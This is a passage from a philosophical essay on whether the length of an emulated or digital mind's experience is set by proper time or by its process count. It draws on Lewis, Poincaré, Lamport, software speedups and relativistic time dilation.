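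According to the thesis, its reasons for caring about subjective time would hold just as well if special relativity were false, or if the minds shared a reference frame. This seems right, and it counts against any argument that relies on the lack of a universal time. In Newton's physics, everyone would agree that the fast run took an hour, and people would still wonder whether Simone had lived for forty years.

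The proper-time view is also incomplete. The thesis raises but does not answer the question of where the experiencer would be if, as some philosophers think, a mind can extend beyond the head. This hardly matters for any mind on Earth. If an emulation ran partly in Garching and partly in Braunschweig, the proper times of its two halves would differ by about 1.4 microseconds a year. It would matter for a mind spread over two ships moving apart at 0.8c, and a supporter of the proper-time view would need a rule for choosing which ship's path to use.

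### What the traveller shows about other minds

A better argument starts from the traveller herself:

- The traveller: her experience lasts as long as her own processes say, whatever clocks on Earth show.
- Same rule: whatever fixes the length of one mind's experience fixes it for every mind.
- Conclusion: an emulation's experience lasts as long as its own processes say, so a faster chip gives it more.

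The same-rule premise is reasonable, since it would be odd for the length of an experience to mean one thing in neurons and another in silicon. The traveller premise rests on the argument from clocks to minds, which is strong for anyone who accepts that brain activity determines experience. To test whether the conclusion follows, we can imagine four minds that share the same memories when a ship leaves at 0.8c and meet when it returns ten Earth years later. Two are ordinary people, and two are emulations on chips that engineers have slowed down or sped up. The table shows how many years each mind experiences between the ship's departure and return.

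| Mind | Frame-time view (Earth's frame) | Proper-time view | Process-count view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at home | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Person on the ship | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Emulation at home, run at 0.6 of human speed | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Emulation on the ship, run at 5/3 of human speed | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The frame-time view fails for the person on the ship, because by the argument from clocks to minds she has lived through six years. Choosing another inertial frame would not reproduce the difference between the sisters. All four stretches of experience begin at the departure and end at the reunion, so any one frame assigns them all the same length. In the frame of the outward flight, for example, that length is 16.7 years.

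Her case fits both of the other views equally well. Her brain always completes one second's worth of steps per second of proper time, so in N = ∫ f dτ the rate f is always 1 and the process count equals the proper time. The two views differ only for the emulations. At the reunion, the slowed emulation at home remembers as much as the woman on the ship, and the accelerated emulation on the ship remembers as much as the woman at home. Radium kept beside each mind, however, decays by the same amount for the two minds on the ship, and by the same amount for the two at home.

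The argument from the traveller fails because "as long as her own processes say" could mean either the proper time along which those processes run or the number of steps they complete. The premise about the traveller is true in both senses, but the conclusion about faster chips requires the second. Similarly, if a factory worker makes exactly ten parts an hour, nobody can tell from her payslips whether the factory pays her by the hour or by the part unless the speed of her machine changes.

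The dependence premise was that if two stretches of brain activity match in every respect, so do the experiences that go with them. It doesn't cover Simone's two runs, which go through the same states in the same order but at very different paces. To repair the argument, a supporter of the process-count view would need to claim that experiences match, in length as well as content, whenever the same states occur in the same order, at any pace. A flight to a star provides no evidence for this stronger claim, because by ship's time the traveller's brain never changes pace.

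Mogensen discusses an argument from the theory of computation that would support the stronger claim, though the argument concerns welfare. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, passes from one configuration to the next by fixed rules. The model does not represent how long the machine spends in a configuration or takes to leave it. If a mind is essentially this kind of computation, elapsed time should make no difference to the mind's character.

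Mogensen rejects this as making too much of a known limitation of the Turing machine model. Critics of the view that thinking is computation have long objected that Turing machines leave out time, and its defenders have replied that one can add assumptions about how long the brain takes for each operation. He thinks conscious experience plainly unfolds in time, so we should presume that a model of it without time is incomplete.

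Mogensen's reply is enough to stop the argument, because a theory can leave out something that matters, as a road map can leave out hills. But it doesn't establish that pace affects how long an experience lasts. A brain in a body has to keep up with traffic and conversation, so its pace affects what it can do. Simone's simulation, however, reproduces the effects of her surroundings along with her brain, and both speed up together. Someone could accept that a complete theory of the mind must include timing and still hold that only the relative timing of the parts matters. This is perhaps the main point on which the two remaining views differ, and the traveller's case does not bear on it.

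### Lewis's personal time

Other arguments avoid this difficulty by defining a person's own time. The best known definition comes from Lewis (1976), who argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* that time travel is strange but possible. A philosophy journal devoted a special issue to his paper, and the *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2026) credits the paper with influencing every later discussion of time travel.

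Lewis distinguished *external time*, which is time itself, from a time traveller's *personal time*, which is roughly what the traveller's wristwatch measures. He used this distinction to resolve the apparent contradiction in a journey that takes an hour but ends a century after it began. The hour is personal time, and the century is external time.

Lewis said "roughly" because a wristwatch can be wrong. If his own watch runs fast, it measures neither external time nor his personal time, and it does not follow that he is a time traveller. He therefore defined personal time by its role in a person's life. The stages of an ordinary person's life follow familiar patterns in external time: infancy comes before old age, memories build up, meals take hours to digest, and hair grows slowly. A time traveller's stages do not follow these patterns in external time, but apart from the choice of a starting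 point, there is exactly one way to assign times to them that restores the patterns. Lewis called the time assigned in this way the traveller's personal time.

A defender of the process-count view can use this definition. If a person's own time is whatever plays the role of time in her life, and the process count plays that role in the one-hour run of Simone's life, then the process count is her own time and measures how long her experiences last.

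The claim about Simone's run is convincing. By the laboratory clock, she learns to walk about 90 seconds after her birth, and the hair she sees grows a centimetre in seven or eight seconds. By the process count, she learns to walk at about a year old, and her hair grows a centimetre in a month. Only dating her stages by the process count gives the patterns of an ordinary life. Lewis's definition also works for the traveller who flies to a star and back, since dating the traveller's stages by proper time restores all the usual patterns.

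The argument's weak point is its last step, from personal time to how long experiences last. Lewis himself granted that personal time "isn't really time", and claimed only that it plays the same role for the traveller as time does for everyone else. He thought it was enough like time for us to use our ordinary vocabulary for it, with due caution. We may say of a traveller about to leave for ancient Rome that Caesar will soon die, meaning soon in the traveller's personal time. In the same way, we may say that Simone was twenty when she met her husband. But Lewis's definition does not establish that she had by then had twenty years of experience, in whatever sense makes one experience longer than another.

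For the traveller at 0.8c, Lewis's disclaimer seems too modest. Her personal time is also her proper time, which physicists have reason to call a real duration independently of her life, because muons and atomic clocks that took the same path would record it too. In the one-hour run, nothing outside the simulation keeps Simone's personal time. The computer's casing and a clock on top of it both age by an hour. Lewis's definition covers both cases, but physics independently supports calling personal time a real duration only in the traveller's case.

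Lewis compared external time to distance as the crow flies and personal time to distance along a winding mountain railway, where a place two miles to the east may be nine miles down the line. Proper time along a path behaves like distance along the track, because every mile of track is the same length. The process count is more like the number of sleepers under the rails, which also increases steadily down the line but depends on how closely the engineers laid them. So the fact that nine miles of track is as real a distance as two miles of air supports the process-count view less than its supporters might hope.

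An opponent could also compare a sped-up emulation to Lewis's faulty watch, which is out of step with everything else in its owner's life. The comparison is unfair to Simone's simulation, where her memories, meals and watch all keep the same time. It is fairer to a mind that acts in the outside world. If an emulation running at a thousand times human speed controls a robot body, then in one calendar year it accumulates a thousand years' worth of memories, while its joints and its friends age by only one. No single way of dating its stages makes all these patterns match those of ordinary people, so Lewis's definition gives it no clear personal time unless someone first decides that the joints don't count as part of it.

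One part of his account helps to settle what counts as a step in the process-count view. Lewis required each stage of a person to depend causally on the stages just before it, in a way that tends to keep things the same. He imagined a demon who creates a man, Fred, out of thin air with randomly chosen characteristics. Much later another man, Sam, comes to resemble Fred exactly as he was when he was created, and the demon destroys Sam. Sam's life followed by Fred's looks like the life of one time traveller, but they are two people because Fred's first stage does not depend on Sam's last. By the same standard, a machine that merely displayed the recorded states of Simone's brain one after another would not be going through her life. Each state would come from the recording and not from the state before, so the display would not add to anyone's process count.

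According to *Time Travel and Metaphysics*, the philosopher Ryan Wasserman objected in 2017 that it is difficult to find regularities general enough to order the stages of any object, whether a person, a particle or a time machine, and to measure how far apart they are. A person's accumulating memories put their stages in order but don't measure the intervals between them, and a muon has neither memories nor hair to track. The same problem limits the argument for digital minds. Simone's simulation copies a human, so it has the human pattern to match, but an AI designed from scratch may have no ordinary counterpart whose life could set the scale.

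### Poincaré on equal durations

The arguments so far have assumed that proper time is a real length and that the step count competes with it. One could deny this and hold that the choice of a standard clock is always a convention. *The Measure of Time* (Poincaré 1913) makes the classic case for this view. The essay first appeared in French in 1898, seven years before Einstein's paper on relativity.

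Poincaré, a French mathematician and physicist, thought that people know the order of their own experiences directly but not their lengths. To him, saying that as much time passes between noon and one as between two and three means nothing until we define equal intervals. He considered it an illusion to believe that we can intuit this equality.

Scientists might measure time with a pendulum and define its beats as equal. But temperature and air resistance affect the beats, so astronomers corrected their best clocks by the stars, which amounts to defining the Earth's rotations as equal. Many astronomers were not content with that either, because they believed that the tides were slowing the Earth down. Poincaré asked what this belief could mean if the Earth's rotation was the standard. The astronomers believed it partly because tidal friction produces heat, and by the conservation of energy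 that heat must come from the energy of the Earth's rotation. The Moon also appeared to be speeding up by more than Newton's law allowed, as it would if the clock used to time it, the Earth, were running slow. Poincaré concluded that the astronomers were in effect defining time so as to keep the conservation of energy and Newton's law true, or more generally so that the equations of mechanics are as simple as possible. In his words, "there is not one way of measuring time more true than another", and the usual way is only more convenient.

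Poincaré also rejected the reply that an imagined perfect clock would solve the problem. Any clock relies on the postulate that the same causes take the same time to produce the same effects. Suppose that two processes in distant places start and finish together, but when both happen again, they start together and one finishes first. If each process took as long the second time as the first, they would have finished together again, so the observations contradict the postulate. Hafele and Keating met a practical form of this problem whenever one of their four caesium clocks shifted relative to the others in flight. On Poincaré's account, attributing the shift to that one clock was the simplest description.

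The argument for the process-count view would then go as follows:

- Convention: no standard clock is truer than another, and we choose one because it is convenient.
- Convenience: for describing a mind, its own steps are the most convenient standard.
- Conclusion: an experience lasts as long as the subject's process count says.

The main reply is that Poincaré's own test, simplicity, favours proper time. Suppose that somebody uses the steps of an emulation as a clock while a puck glides over frictionless ice beside the computer at a steady speed v. For each step of the program, the puck covers a distance v/f, where f is the process rate. If an engineer speeds up the chip, the puck covers less ground per step, so by this clock it slows down although nothing touches it. With N as the number of steps, the apparent acceleration is

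d²x/dN² = −v f′/f³,

where f′ is how quickly f is changing. Anyone who kept time this way would have to add to mechanics a force that acts on every moving object in the world whenever one engineer adjusts one chip. The tides gave astronomers a reason to correct the Earth. The same reasoning gives a much better one to correct the chip.

Relativity changed Poincaré's picture by giving each worldline its own time, but his test carries over well. The laws of moving bodies are simplest in terms of proper time, τ, and a muon, an atom and a quartz crystal on the same path all obey simple laws in terms of the same τ. Poincaré could still call using τ a matter of convenience, but the same choice works for every kind of matter physicists have tested, so the word "convention" suggests more freedom than anyone has.

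The reply does not rule out counting steps when f is constant, because f′ is then zero and the puck moves steadily by the step count too. Counting steps is in that case only a change of unit, like measuring in minutes instead of seconds, and the laws are equally simple in either unit. Simone's two runs each have a constant rate. Simplicity still settles how their durations compare if both are measured in the same unit, because any physical clock will show that one took 350,000 times as long as the other. They are equally long only if each computer has its own unit, so the question becomes whether two minds should share a unit.

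Poincaré raised nearly the same question. He compared two consciousnesses to two worlds, neither of which can enter the other, and asked by what right we measure them by the same standard. He suggested that this might be like trying to measure length with a gram. His doubt counts as much against the process-count view as against its rival, though it may seem to favour giving each mind its own time. If we have no right to compare durations between two minds, we also have no right to say that Simone's two runs lasted equally long.

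Mogensen faces the same difficulty in defining when two such runs are indistinguishable to the people in them. He counts two experiences as indistinguishable if, at each corresponding moment, neither subject could tell from how things seem to her then which one she is having. This test requires a way to decide which moments correspond. If they are matched by identical clocks that start when the experiences start, the runs are easy to tell apart, because twenty minutes in, Simone is a teenager in the one-hour run and a newborn baby in the forty-year run. If they are matched by how far along each Simone is in her life, the runs are indistinguishable. Mogensen admits that matching by clocks assumes that objective duration is what matters, and argues that matching by place in the life assumes that it is not.

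He then tries dropping the choice, and calls two experiences indistinguishable if there is *some* way to pair up their moments so that the subjects cannot tell the difference. This makes too many experiences count as the same. A mind with almost no memory could have a constant pain for one second, or the same pain for two. If we pair each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer, the subject could not notice a difference within any pair, yet one pain is twice as long. A supporter of the process-count view can reply that the longer pain contains twice as many steps if the mind runs at the same speed in both cases. But this reply already uses the step count to measure length, so it cannot be an argument for measuring length that way.

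*The Subject in Subjective Time* makes a different case for treating the choice as open. It argues that we do not observe our experience spread out evenly along physical time but reconstruct it that way afterwards, and that the reconstruction is a choice. It compares experience to a hormone that a brain processes. If the brain runs at half speed, the same number of molecules takes twice as long to process. Adding up the molecules in use in snapshots taken every second would give twice the total, but nobody would say that the slow brain had processed twice as much hormone. On this basis, the thesis questions whether we should measure the amount of an experience by adding up snapshots.

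This is a good reason to doubt that snapshots are the only way to measure an *amount* of experience. It is weaker as an argument about length, though the author mostly argues about amounts. A slow tap takes longer than a fast one to fill an identical bucket. If the hormone is the right comparison, Simone's two runs may contain the same amount of experience while one lasts an hour and the other forty years.

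Poincaré's criterion can also be applied to the mind. He was concerned with the equations of mechanics, but a psychologist who studied emulations might look for the measure of time that made the laws of memory and attention simplest. If a phone number fades from an emulation's memory after twenty seconds' worth of steps, it does so at every chip speed, whereas in proper time the psychologist would need a different figure for each chip. But this shows only that the step count is convenient for one science. If no measure is truer than another, then the step count is not the true length of an experience either, and the convention premise undercuts the conclusion it was supposed to support.

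### Lamport's clocks without durations

Computer scientists already use clocks, inspired by relativity, that count steps instead of seconds. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Leslie Lamport (1978) considered a network of computers that communicate by sending messages. An airline, for example, wants to grant a reservation if the request came before the flight was full. If the request and the last sale happened on different machines, it may be impossible to say which came first.

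In his later notes on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport traces the idea to a memo in which Paul Johnson and Bob Thomas proposed stamping each message with a time. He writes that he had a "solid, visceral understanding of special relativity" and saw at once what they were trying to do. He told Communications of the ACM that the notion of "at the same time" is relative, while causality is invariant. Observers can disagree about which of two events came first only if neither could have caused the other.

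Lamport therefore defined "happened before" without using clocks. One event happened before another if it came earlier in the same process, if it was the sending of a message and the other was the receipt of that message, or if a chain of such links joins them. If no chain joins two events in either direction, they are *concurrent*. In relativity, one event precedes another in every frame if a signal could have passed from the first to the second, whereas Lamport counted only the messages that computers actually sent. If someone on Earth sneezes in year one-half and nobody signals the star, the sneeze still precedes the ship's arrival at the star in every frame, but the two events are concurrent in Lamport's sense.

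His *logical clocks* are registers that put a number on each event. Two rules keep them consistent:

- A process advances its clock between any two of its own events.
- Every message carries the sender's reading, and the receiver sets its clock later than that reading before it records the message as having arrived.

It follows that if one event happened before another, it has the lower number. A lower number doesn't prove that an event happened first, because concurrent events can be numbered in any order. Lamport pointed out that these clocks can be counters with no timing mechanism, and Plus Magazine quotes him as saying "they're just counters".

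Logical clocks give the process-count view some help with minds that run on many chips at once. If each clock advances by one per event and never jumps further than it must, an event's number is the length of the longest chain of events up to and including it. So a mind that runs a thousand steps on each of two chips in parallel, with no messages between them, reaches a count of a thousand, not two thousand. Supporters of the view who worry that adding parallel chips would lengthen an experience could use this count.

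But the numbers depend on what counts as an event. Lamport allowed an event to be running a whole subprogram or a single machine instruction, depending on the application. The gap between two numbers also does not measure elapsed time. If a computer's clock reads 3 when it receives a message stamped 7, the clock jumps to 8, although the computer has recorded only one new event. In one of Lamport's diagrams, crooked lines connect equal readings on different computers. He redrew it with straight lines, which stretched some intervals and squeezed others, and remarked that without physical time there was no way to decide which picture was better.

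Lamport pointed out that a system with only logical clocks cannot distinguish a failed process from one that is pausing between events. A user can tell that a computer has crashed only because he has been waiting too long for a response. Lamport also found that the order logical clocks give events can be wrong. Suppose someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on another computer. The friend's request may get the lower number, because the phone call was not a message in the system.

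One of his remedies was to use physical clocks, which must run at very nearly the correct rate. Typical crystal clocks are off by about one part in a million, or a tenth of a second a day. He called it "one of the mysteries of the universe" that such clocks can run independently of one another and still give causes earlier times than their effects. Logical clocks have to exchange messages to do this. Two copies of Simone's program that never communicate would show the same final count even if one had finished in an hour and the other had taken forty years, and someone would need a physical clock to tell which was which.

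## Where running software faster differs from time dilation

A clock on the wall would show one hour for one run of Simone's life and forty years for the other, because changing a computer's speed does not affect the clock. If someone instead slowed the run by moving the computer at close to the speed of light, a clock travelling with it would slow too. A supporter of the process-count view who cites the traveller as a precedent has to address this difference and several others, most of which follow from it.

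### One process or everything on board

If an engineer moves an emulation to a chip that runs it a thousand times faster, a quartz watch lying on the computer's case still keeps normal time, and its battery lasts just as long. If she instead launched the computer and the watch together at 0.8c, the emulation, the watch and the draining of its battery would all slow by the same factor, as measured from the ground.

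Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares fast emulations with a room in an anime series where a year passes inside for each day outside. Everything in the room gets the extra time, including the occupant's body, so she eats a year's food and comes out a year older. The essay finds few uses for the room, partly because of the burden on a human user and partly because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part took. If a chemist spends nine-tenths of a project thinking and the rest waiting for a reaction in a laboratory outside, the room can make the project at most ten times faster.

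Gwern concludes that an emulation would avoid or could reduce most of the room's disadvantages. That seems right, because running the software faster does not make more time pass for the hardware, which ages by a day while the emulation does a year's thinking.

*Messing With Time*, a blog post about a book on time, predicts that if we sped up all our own processes, we would feel no different, because our internal clocks would stay in step with one another. But we would notice outside processes happening much less often compared with our thoughts and movements.

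### Light at 300 kilometres per second

The traveller's experiments on board come out as they did in dock. A mind on a faster chip gets strange results if it observes the outside world and measures time in its own seconds, where one own second is the time it takes to complete one second's worth of steps. At a speedup of 1,000, an ordinary second contains 1,000 own seconds. For light, this gives

c = 300,000 km / 1 s = 300,000 km / 1,000 own seconds = 300 km per own second.

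Gravity is an acceleration, so the unit of time comes in twice:

g = 9.8 m / (1 s)² = 9.8 m / (1,000 own seconds)² = 0.0000098 m per own second squared.

A mind running a thousand times faster would measure the acceleration of a falling object as a millionth of the usual figure. A pen dropped from 1.25 metres lands after about half a second, which is over eight minutes by the mind's own clock. The highest note a young person can hear, at about 20,000 vibrations a second, would make only 20 vibrations a second by that clock, which is about the lowest pitch people can hear. A well-lit office would look little brighter than a moonlit street, because the mind's camera would collect only a thousandth of the usual light in each of the mind's seconds.

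The LessWrong post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* calculates that at a millionfold speedup, light would cover 300 metres per subjective second, roughly the speed of a jetliner, and a message to a distant internet site would take a subjective day or two to arrive. For a billionfold speedup, the post gives 300 centimetres per subjective second, but the correct figure is 30 centimetres. Scientific American's *Being Mister Fantastic* describes a world in which light takes a second to cover a metre, which is what a mind would experience at a speedup of about 300 million. If a block of ice around that mind suddenly became transparent, the mind would see a spherical wall moving away in all directions at the speed of light.

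The forum post calls this "subjective relativity" and describes it as an effective time dilation. The name is unfortunate because time dilation doesn't change the measured speed of light, but a software speedup does. The post does acknowledge that the speed of light is the same for everyone in "atomic seconds".

The odd results come only from an odd choice of unit, as a supporter of the process-count view can object. If the fast mind defined its second by the vibrations of caesium atoms, as physicists do, it would get the usual values for c and g. It would find the usual formula for time dilation with either unit, since γ depends only on the ratio v/c. But with caesium seconds, the mind would find that it counts to sixty in 0.06 seconds. Changing the unit moves the mismatch from the light to the mind's own thoughts, and no unit removes it from both. The traveller finds no mismatch anywhere,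 whereas the fast mind can detect its speedup by dropping a pen and counting as it falls.

### Meetings and pauses

When two crews pass each other in steady motion, each finds the other's clocks slow. With a software speedup, both sides agree on which is faster. If an emulation at human speed makes a video call to one running a thousand times faster, a five-second sentence from the slow one lasts 83 minutes for the fast one, and an hour-long lecture from the fast one lasts less than four seconds for the slow one. Observers also agree on which of two clocks at different heights runs faster, so a speedup resembles gravitational time dilation more closely than it resembles the effect of motion. But height affects every clock on a shelf, while a speedup affects only the software being run faster.

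Travel also can't give the traveler extra time. Suppose a novelist has a year to deliver a book to her publisher and wants as much writing time as possible. Staying at home is close to her best option, since any trip at high speed shortens her year. Moving far away from the Earth's gravity would add only 22 milliseconds a year. To get a thousand years of writing time while her publisher ages by one, she has to send the publisher on a round trip at 0.9999995c and live for a thousand years herself. An emulated novelist on a fast chip can do a thousand years' worth of writing while everyone else ages by one.

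This affects how the precedent can be used, because most writers on digital minds care about speedups. The traveller who lives through six years while ten pass at home resembles an emulation on a slow chip, but nothing in relativity resembles a mind that fits ten thousand years' worth of steps between a departure and a reunion ten years apart. One could take the traveller as the baseline and say her sister got more time, but the sister got only ten years, like everyone else who stayed home.

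Pausing a program also has no counterpart in travel. If an engineer freezes an emulation for a year and restarts it, a year of proper time has passed for the chip, but the program has taken no steps. A traveller's clock always advances between two events on her path, and no speed stops her thoughts while her watch keeps going. *Causal Event Networks* (2014) raises a harder case, in which someone freezes a machine that is just like a brain and restarts it in time steps that are years apart. The question is whether its consciousness will bridge the gaps if it processes the same information.

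Both of the remaining views can deny that a year's freeze adds a year of experience. On the process-count view, this is because a frozen program takes no steps. A supporter of the proper-time view can say that proper time measures how long experiences last, and that a frozen program has none. But she then has to explain what counts as a pause. An engineer can run a program at half speed by stopping the chip for half of every millisecond, and processors do something like this to avoid overheating. The supporter has to deduct some pauses to exclude the frozen year, but if she deducts every pause, the half-speed run lasts exactly as long in experience as the full-speed run, which is what her opponents believe.

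She could set a limit, perhaps the length of a single conscious moment, and count only gaps shorter than that. For a human brain, experiments suggest a length between tens and hundreds of milliseconds. For an emulation, the length of a moment presumably depends on how fast the program runs. A limit of 100 milliseconds of wall-clock time would therefore seem arbitrary, while a limit set in program steps would bring the step count back into the proper-time view. This difficulty for her view does not come from relativity.

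### What to count

The proper time along a path doesn't depend on which good clock measures it, whereas a process count depends on a choice of step.

The choice widens if the thing to count is supposed to be experience. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, a draft paper, asks whether the felt length of an experience could consist in the amount of information that flows through it. He finds at least four things that "amount of information" could mean:

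- how improbable the scene was beforehand, which is how information theorists count bits
- how large a representation the brain needs for the scene
- how finely the senses resolve time or space
- how many noticeable events the scene contains that the brain could use to judge how long it took

Lee thinks most of these measures give different totals for different senses, and for the same sense in different circumstances, even though time doesn't seem to pass at different rates. For example, hearing resolves time much more finely than vision, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Closing one's eyes greatly reduces the flow of information without making time seem to pass faster. Lee grants that a brain might use the flow of information as a clock, but thinks this would make it a cause of felt duration, not felt duration itself.

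The process-count view is not quite his target, since a brain doesn't take noticeably fewer steps when its owner closes her eyes. The view also works well for Simone's case, because her two runs pass through the same states and so match on all four of Lee's measures and on any count of chip cycles converted to a common scale. It is harder to apply when the minds differ. If an engineer gives an emulation ears that resolve sound twice as finely, an hour of music may contain more information than before but the same number of simulated milliseconds. A supporter of the process-count view has to choose which of these to count, and the emulation's behaviour need not settle the choice.

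Lee himself argues that extended experiences have no built-in felt length, only a length that they seem to have had when the subject looks back on them. He also denies that objective duration is part of what an experience is like. If he is right, neither proper time nor the step count measures felt duration. Proper time is the unique measure of objective duration, while the step count is one of many measures of how much processing took place.

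### A simulated world with its own clocks

The best reply to most of these differences is that they arise because the fast mind is looking out at our world, which Simone never does. Her simulation includes her surroundings, so her pen takes half a second to fall by her watch, and light in her world covers 300,000 kilometres in a simulated second. If the engineers double the speed of the computer, the pen, the light, the watch and Simone all speed up together, and no experiment by her or any simulated physicist would reveal the change. Similarly, no experiment inside a closed, steadily moving cabin would reveal its motion to the crew.

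Simulating Simone's world along with her restores much of the analogy. Within that world, a speedup affects every process by the same factor, as motion does, and local experiments come out as usual. It also partly answers the objection about what to count. A simulated world has a time variable in its own equations, and her quartz watch, her heart and her radium all follow it. Rewriting the program to take smaller steps would not change that variable. Someone who says that Simone lived for forty years can therefore cite every clock she saw as evidence.

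But the reply supports measuring Simone's life by her world's time, which can differ from the number of steps her mind takes. If a simulated drug halves the speed of her simulated brain for an afternoon, the afternoon lasts four hours by her wall clock and two by her process count. The same questions about emulations and wall clocks then arise inside the simulation. Someone who wants to follow relativity closely should probably measure her life by simulated proper time, including its dilation if she takes a simulated rocket. The reply also doesn't help with the upload that watches a mug fall in our world, or the emulated prisoner whose sentence a human court has to set, because neither has a separate world whose clocks could speed up with them.

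The simulation must also receive no input from outside, or its inhabitants could detect its speed. Suppose the program takes its random numbers from a Geiger counter that clicks a thousand times a second. In the forty-year run there is a click every simulated millisecond. In the one-hour run there is one about every six simulated minutes, and a simulated physicist with access to the numbers could notice that something was wrong. A live video feed or an internet clock would reveal the speed at once. By contrast, the crew of a ship can look out of the window and learn how fast the stars are moving relative to them, but they will find no fact about whether they or the stars are really moving. If Simone looked out, she and we would agree that her world was running 350,000 times faster than ours.

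The simulation hides changes in how fast it runs, whereas a traveller in the cabin feels the acceleration when her speed changes. The engineers could run Simone's childhood in a minute and the rest of her life in 59, or stop the computer for a century while she was lifting a cup, and she would notice nothing. So people inside a simulation can't tell how fast it runs because nothing gets in from outside, not because of anything like the principle of relativity. The same would be true if the simulated physics were Newton's or a cartoon's.

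An opponent can object that it isn't obvious why a simulated year should be a year if a simulated kilometre isn't a kilometre. When Simone walks a kilometre to the shops, nobody thinks there is a kilometre inside the computer. The natural answer is that, assuming substrate neutrality, her experiences are real even though the road isn't, and that a real experience of a year's events is a year of experience. Whether the second claim follows from the first depends on what an experience of time is.

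On Lee's "atomic" view, one experience can present a flash as coming before a bang without having an earlier part for the flash and a later part for the bang. If so, the clocks in Simone's world help to fix what her experiences present, but how long the experiences last is a separate matter. Integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with the causal structure of the system that has it, helps her side more. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) uses it to explain why time feels as if it flows. Small units called moments relate to one another, and when many of them link up in a consistent direction they form a "causal flow". The feeling of flow would then depend on structure, so a faster machine with the same structure would have the same feeling. But proponents of the theory generally deny that ordinary computers have the right structure, and explaining why time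 seems to flow doesn't by itself settle how much time has passed.

The reply therefore shows that Simone's situation is like the traveller's during the cruise, when everything on board has aged by the same amount. The similarity ends at the reunion. Everything that made the trip is then evidence of how much the traveller has aged, but nothing outside the simulation is evidence of Simone's forty years.

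### Minds spread over distance

One difference favours the step count over proper time. Proper time is defined along a path, and the parts of a mind follow slightly different paths, so the whole mind has no single exact proper time. Pruss (2020), in *Relativity, brains and the unity of consciousness*, credits an undergraduate with pointing out that even wobbling one's head moves some parts of the brain faster than others.

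The differences between reference frames are tiny for human brains. Pruss (2016), in *Relativity, simultaneity, minds and brains*, notes that light crosses a brain of about 15 centimetres in half a nanosecond. But he suggests that there could be beings with bigger and faster brains for which the effects would matter. In principle, they arise even for us. Pruss (2025), in *An argument for dualism from Special Relativity and unity of consciousness*, imagines two conscious states, based in different regions of the brain, that overlap by a picosecond. Light travels only 0.3 millimetres in that time, so if the regions are farther apart, there is a frame in which the states don't overlap. Pruss again uses this against physicalism, and says that a physicalist should deny that there is always an absolute fact about whether two conscious states are simultaneous. He has doubts about the unity of consciousness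 because of patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have separated.

Adding a special frame to physics could restore an absolute fact. Pruss replies that the frame would then matter to minds and to nothing else in physics, which hardly helps a physicalist. In the 2020 post he prefers to say that, unless there is an absolute present, the mind has its own timeline, different from that of the brain or any part of it. A dualist can easily accept this. Sinhababu quotes a definition of dualism from Lee's *Consciousness in a Space-Time World* (2007), on which some mental events or substances do not owe their existence to non-mental events. Such mental events need not share the brain's timing.

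Pruss also offers materialists a model that is close to the step count. The electrical signals in a computer take time to move and settle, but the chip's clock synchronises them, so a programmer can work with a sequence of ticks and treat everything within a tick as simultaneous. He doubts that the brain has a global clock, but a digital mind could well have one.

A materialist can also give up the idea that an experience needs all its parts at a single instant. Power (2010), in *Complex experience, relativity and abandoning simultaneity*, argues from special relativity that the structure of an experience extends over time, and that a static experience is implausible. Relativity would favour this view because, when an experience has parts in different places, which parts exist at the same instant depends on the frame. An experience that takes time can include all of them in every frame. Lee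 likewise holds that the brain processes underlying his atoms of experience take time, although the atoms have no shorter experiences as parts.

Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, derives a limit on how far apart the parts of a mind can be. The derivation assumes that a unified moment of experience contains an instant at which all its ingredients are true together, and that the places carrying those ingredients exchange signals in both directions within the moment's time window, θ. If signals travel at no more than v, a round trip fits into the window only if the two places are at most vθ/2 apart. When every place has to communicate directly with every other, the diameter can therefore be at most vθ/2. When all the places communicate through a central hub, each can be vθ/2 from the hub, so the diameter can reach vθ. With a window of 20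 milliseconds and nerve signals at 10 metres per second, the limits are 10 centimetres without a hub and 20 centimetres with one, so a brain 15 centimetres across fits only with a hub. Bennett presents these as order-of-magnitude figures and stresses that the bound does not hold if either assumption is false.

If a moment of experience takes a fixed number of steps, running a mind faster shortens the window for each moment, so even signals at the speed of light travel less far within it.

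| Speedup | Length of a 20-millisecond moment by an outside clock | Largest diameter with a hub and signals at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 milliseconds | 6,000 km |
| 1,000 | 20 microseconds | 6 km |
| 1 million | 20 nanoseconds | 6 m |
| 1 billion | 20 picoseconds | 6 mm |

The LessWrong post concludes that a mind sped up a billionfold could be as large as a desktop computer, partly because it overestimates how far light travels in a clock cycle by another factor of ten. At 100 billion cycles a second, light travels three millimetres per cycle.

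At these limits, Bennett's first assumption faces Pruss's problem. Light takes the whole moment to cross the six-metre mind, so any overlap between ingredients on opposite sides is short enough to vanish in some other frame. Whether the moment contains the required instant therefore depends on the frame. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls the strict requirement Chord and contrasts it with Arpeggio, which lets the ingredients of a conscious moment be spread across the window, like the notes of a broken chord. Arpeggio is easier to reconcile with relativity, but neither paper shows which requirement is correct.

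The clearest case against assigning a mind a single proper time is a mind split between two machines, one orbiting the other. Suppose one machine sits at the centre of the muon ring at CERN and the other circulates with the muons, at a γ of 29. The ring is 14 metres across, so messages between the machines take only 23 nanoseconds. Each machine waits for the other's latest result before taking its next step, so both complete the same number of steps. When an hour has passed at the centre, about two minutes have passed for the circling machine. On the proper-time view, the mind's experience lasted an hour along one path and two minutes along the other, with no basis for choosing between them. On the process-count view, the experience has one duration, set by the number of steps. All frames also agree on the causal order of the steps, because each step depends on the ones before it, and Lamport's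 counters could number them without any physical clock.

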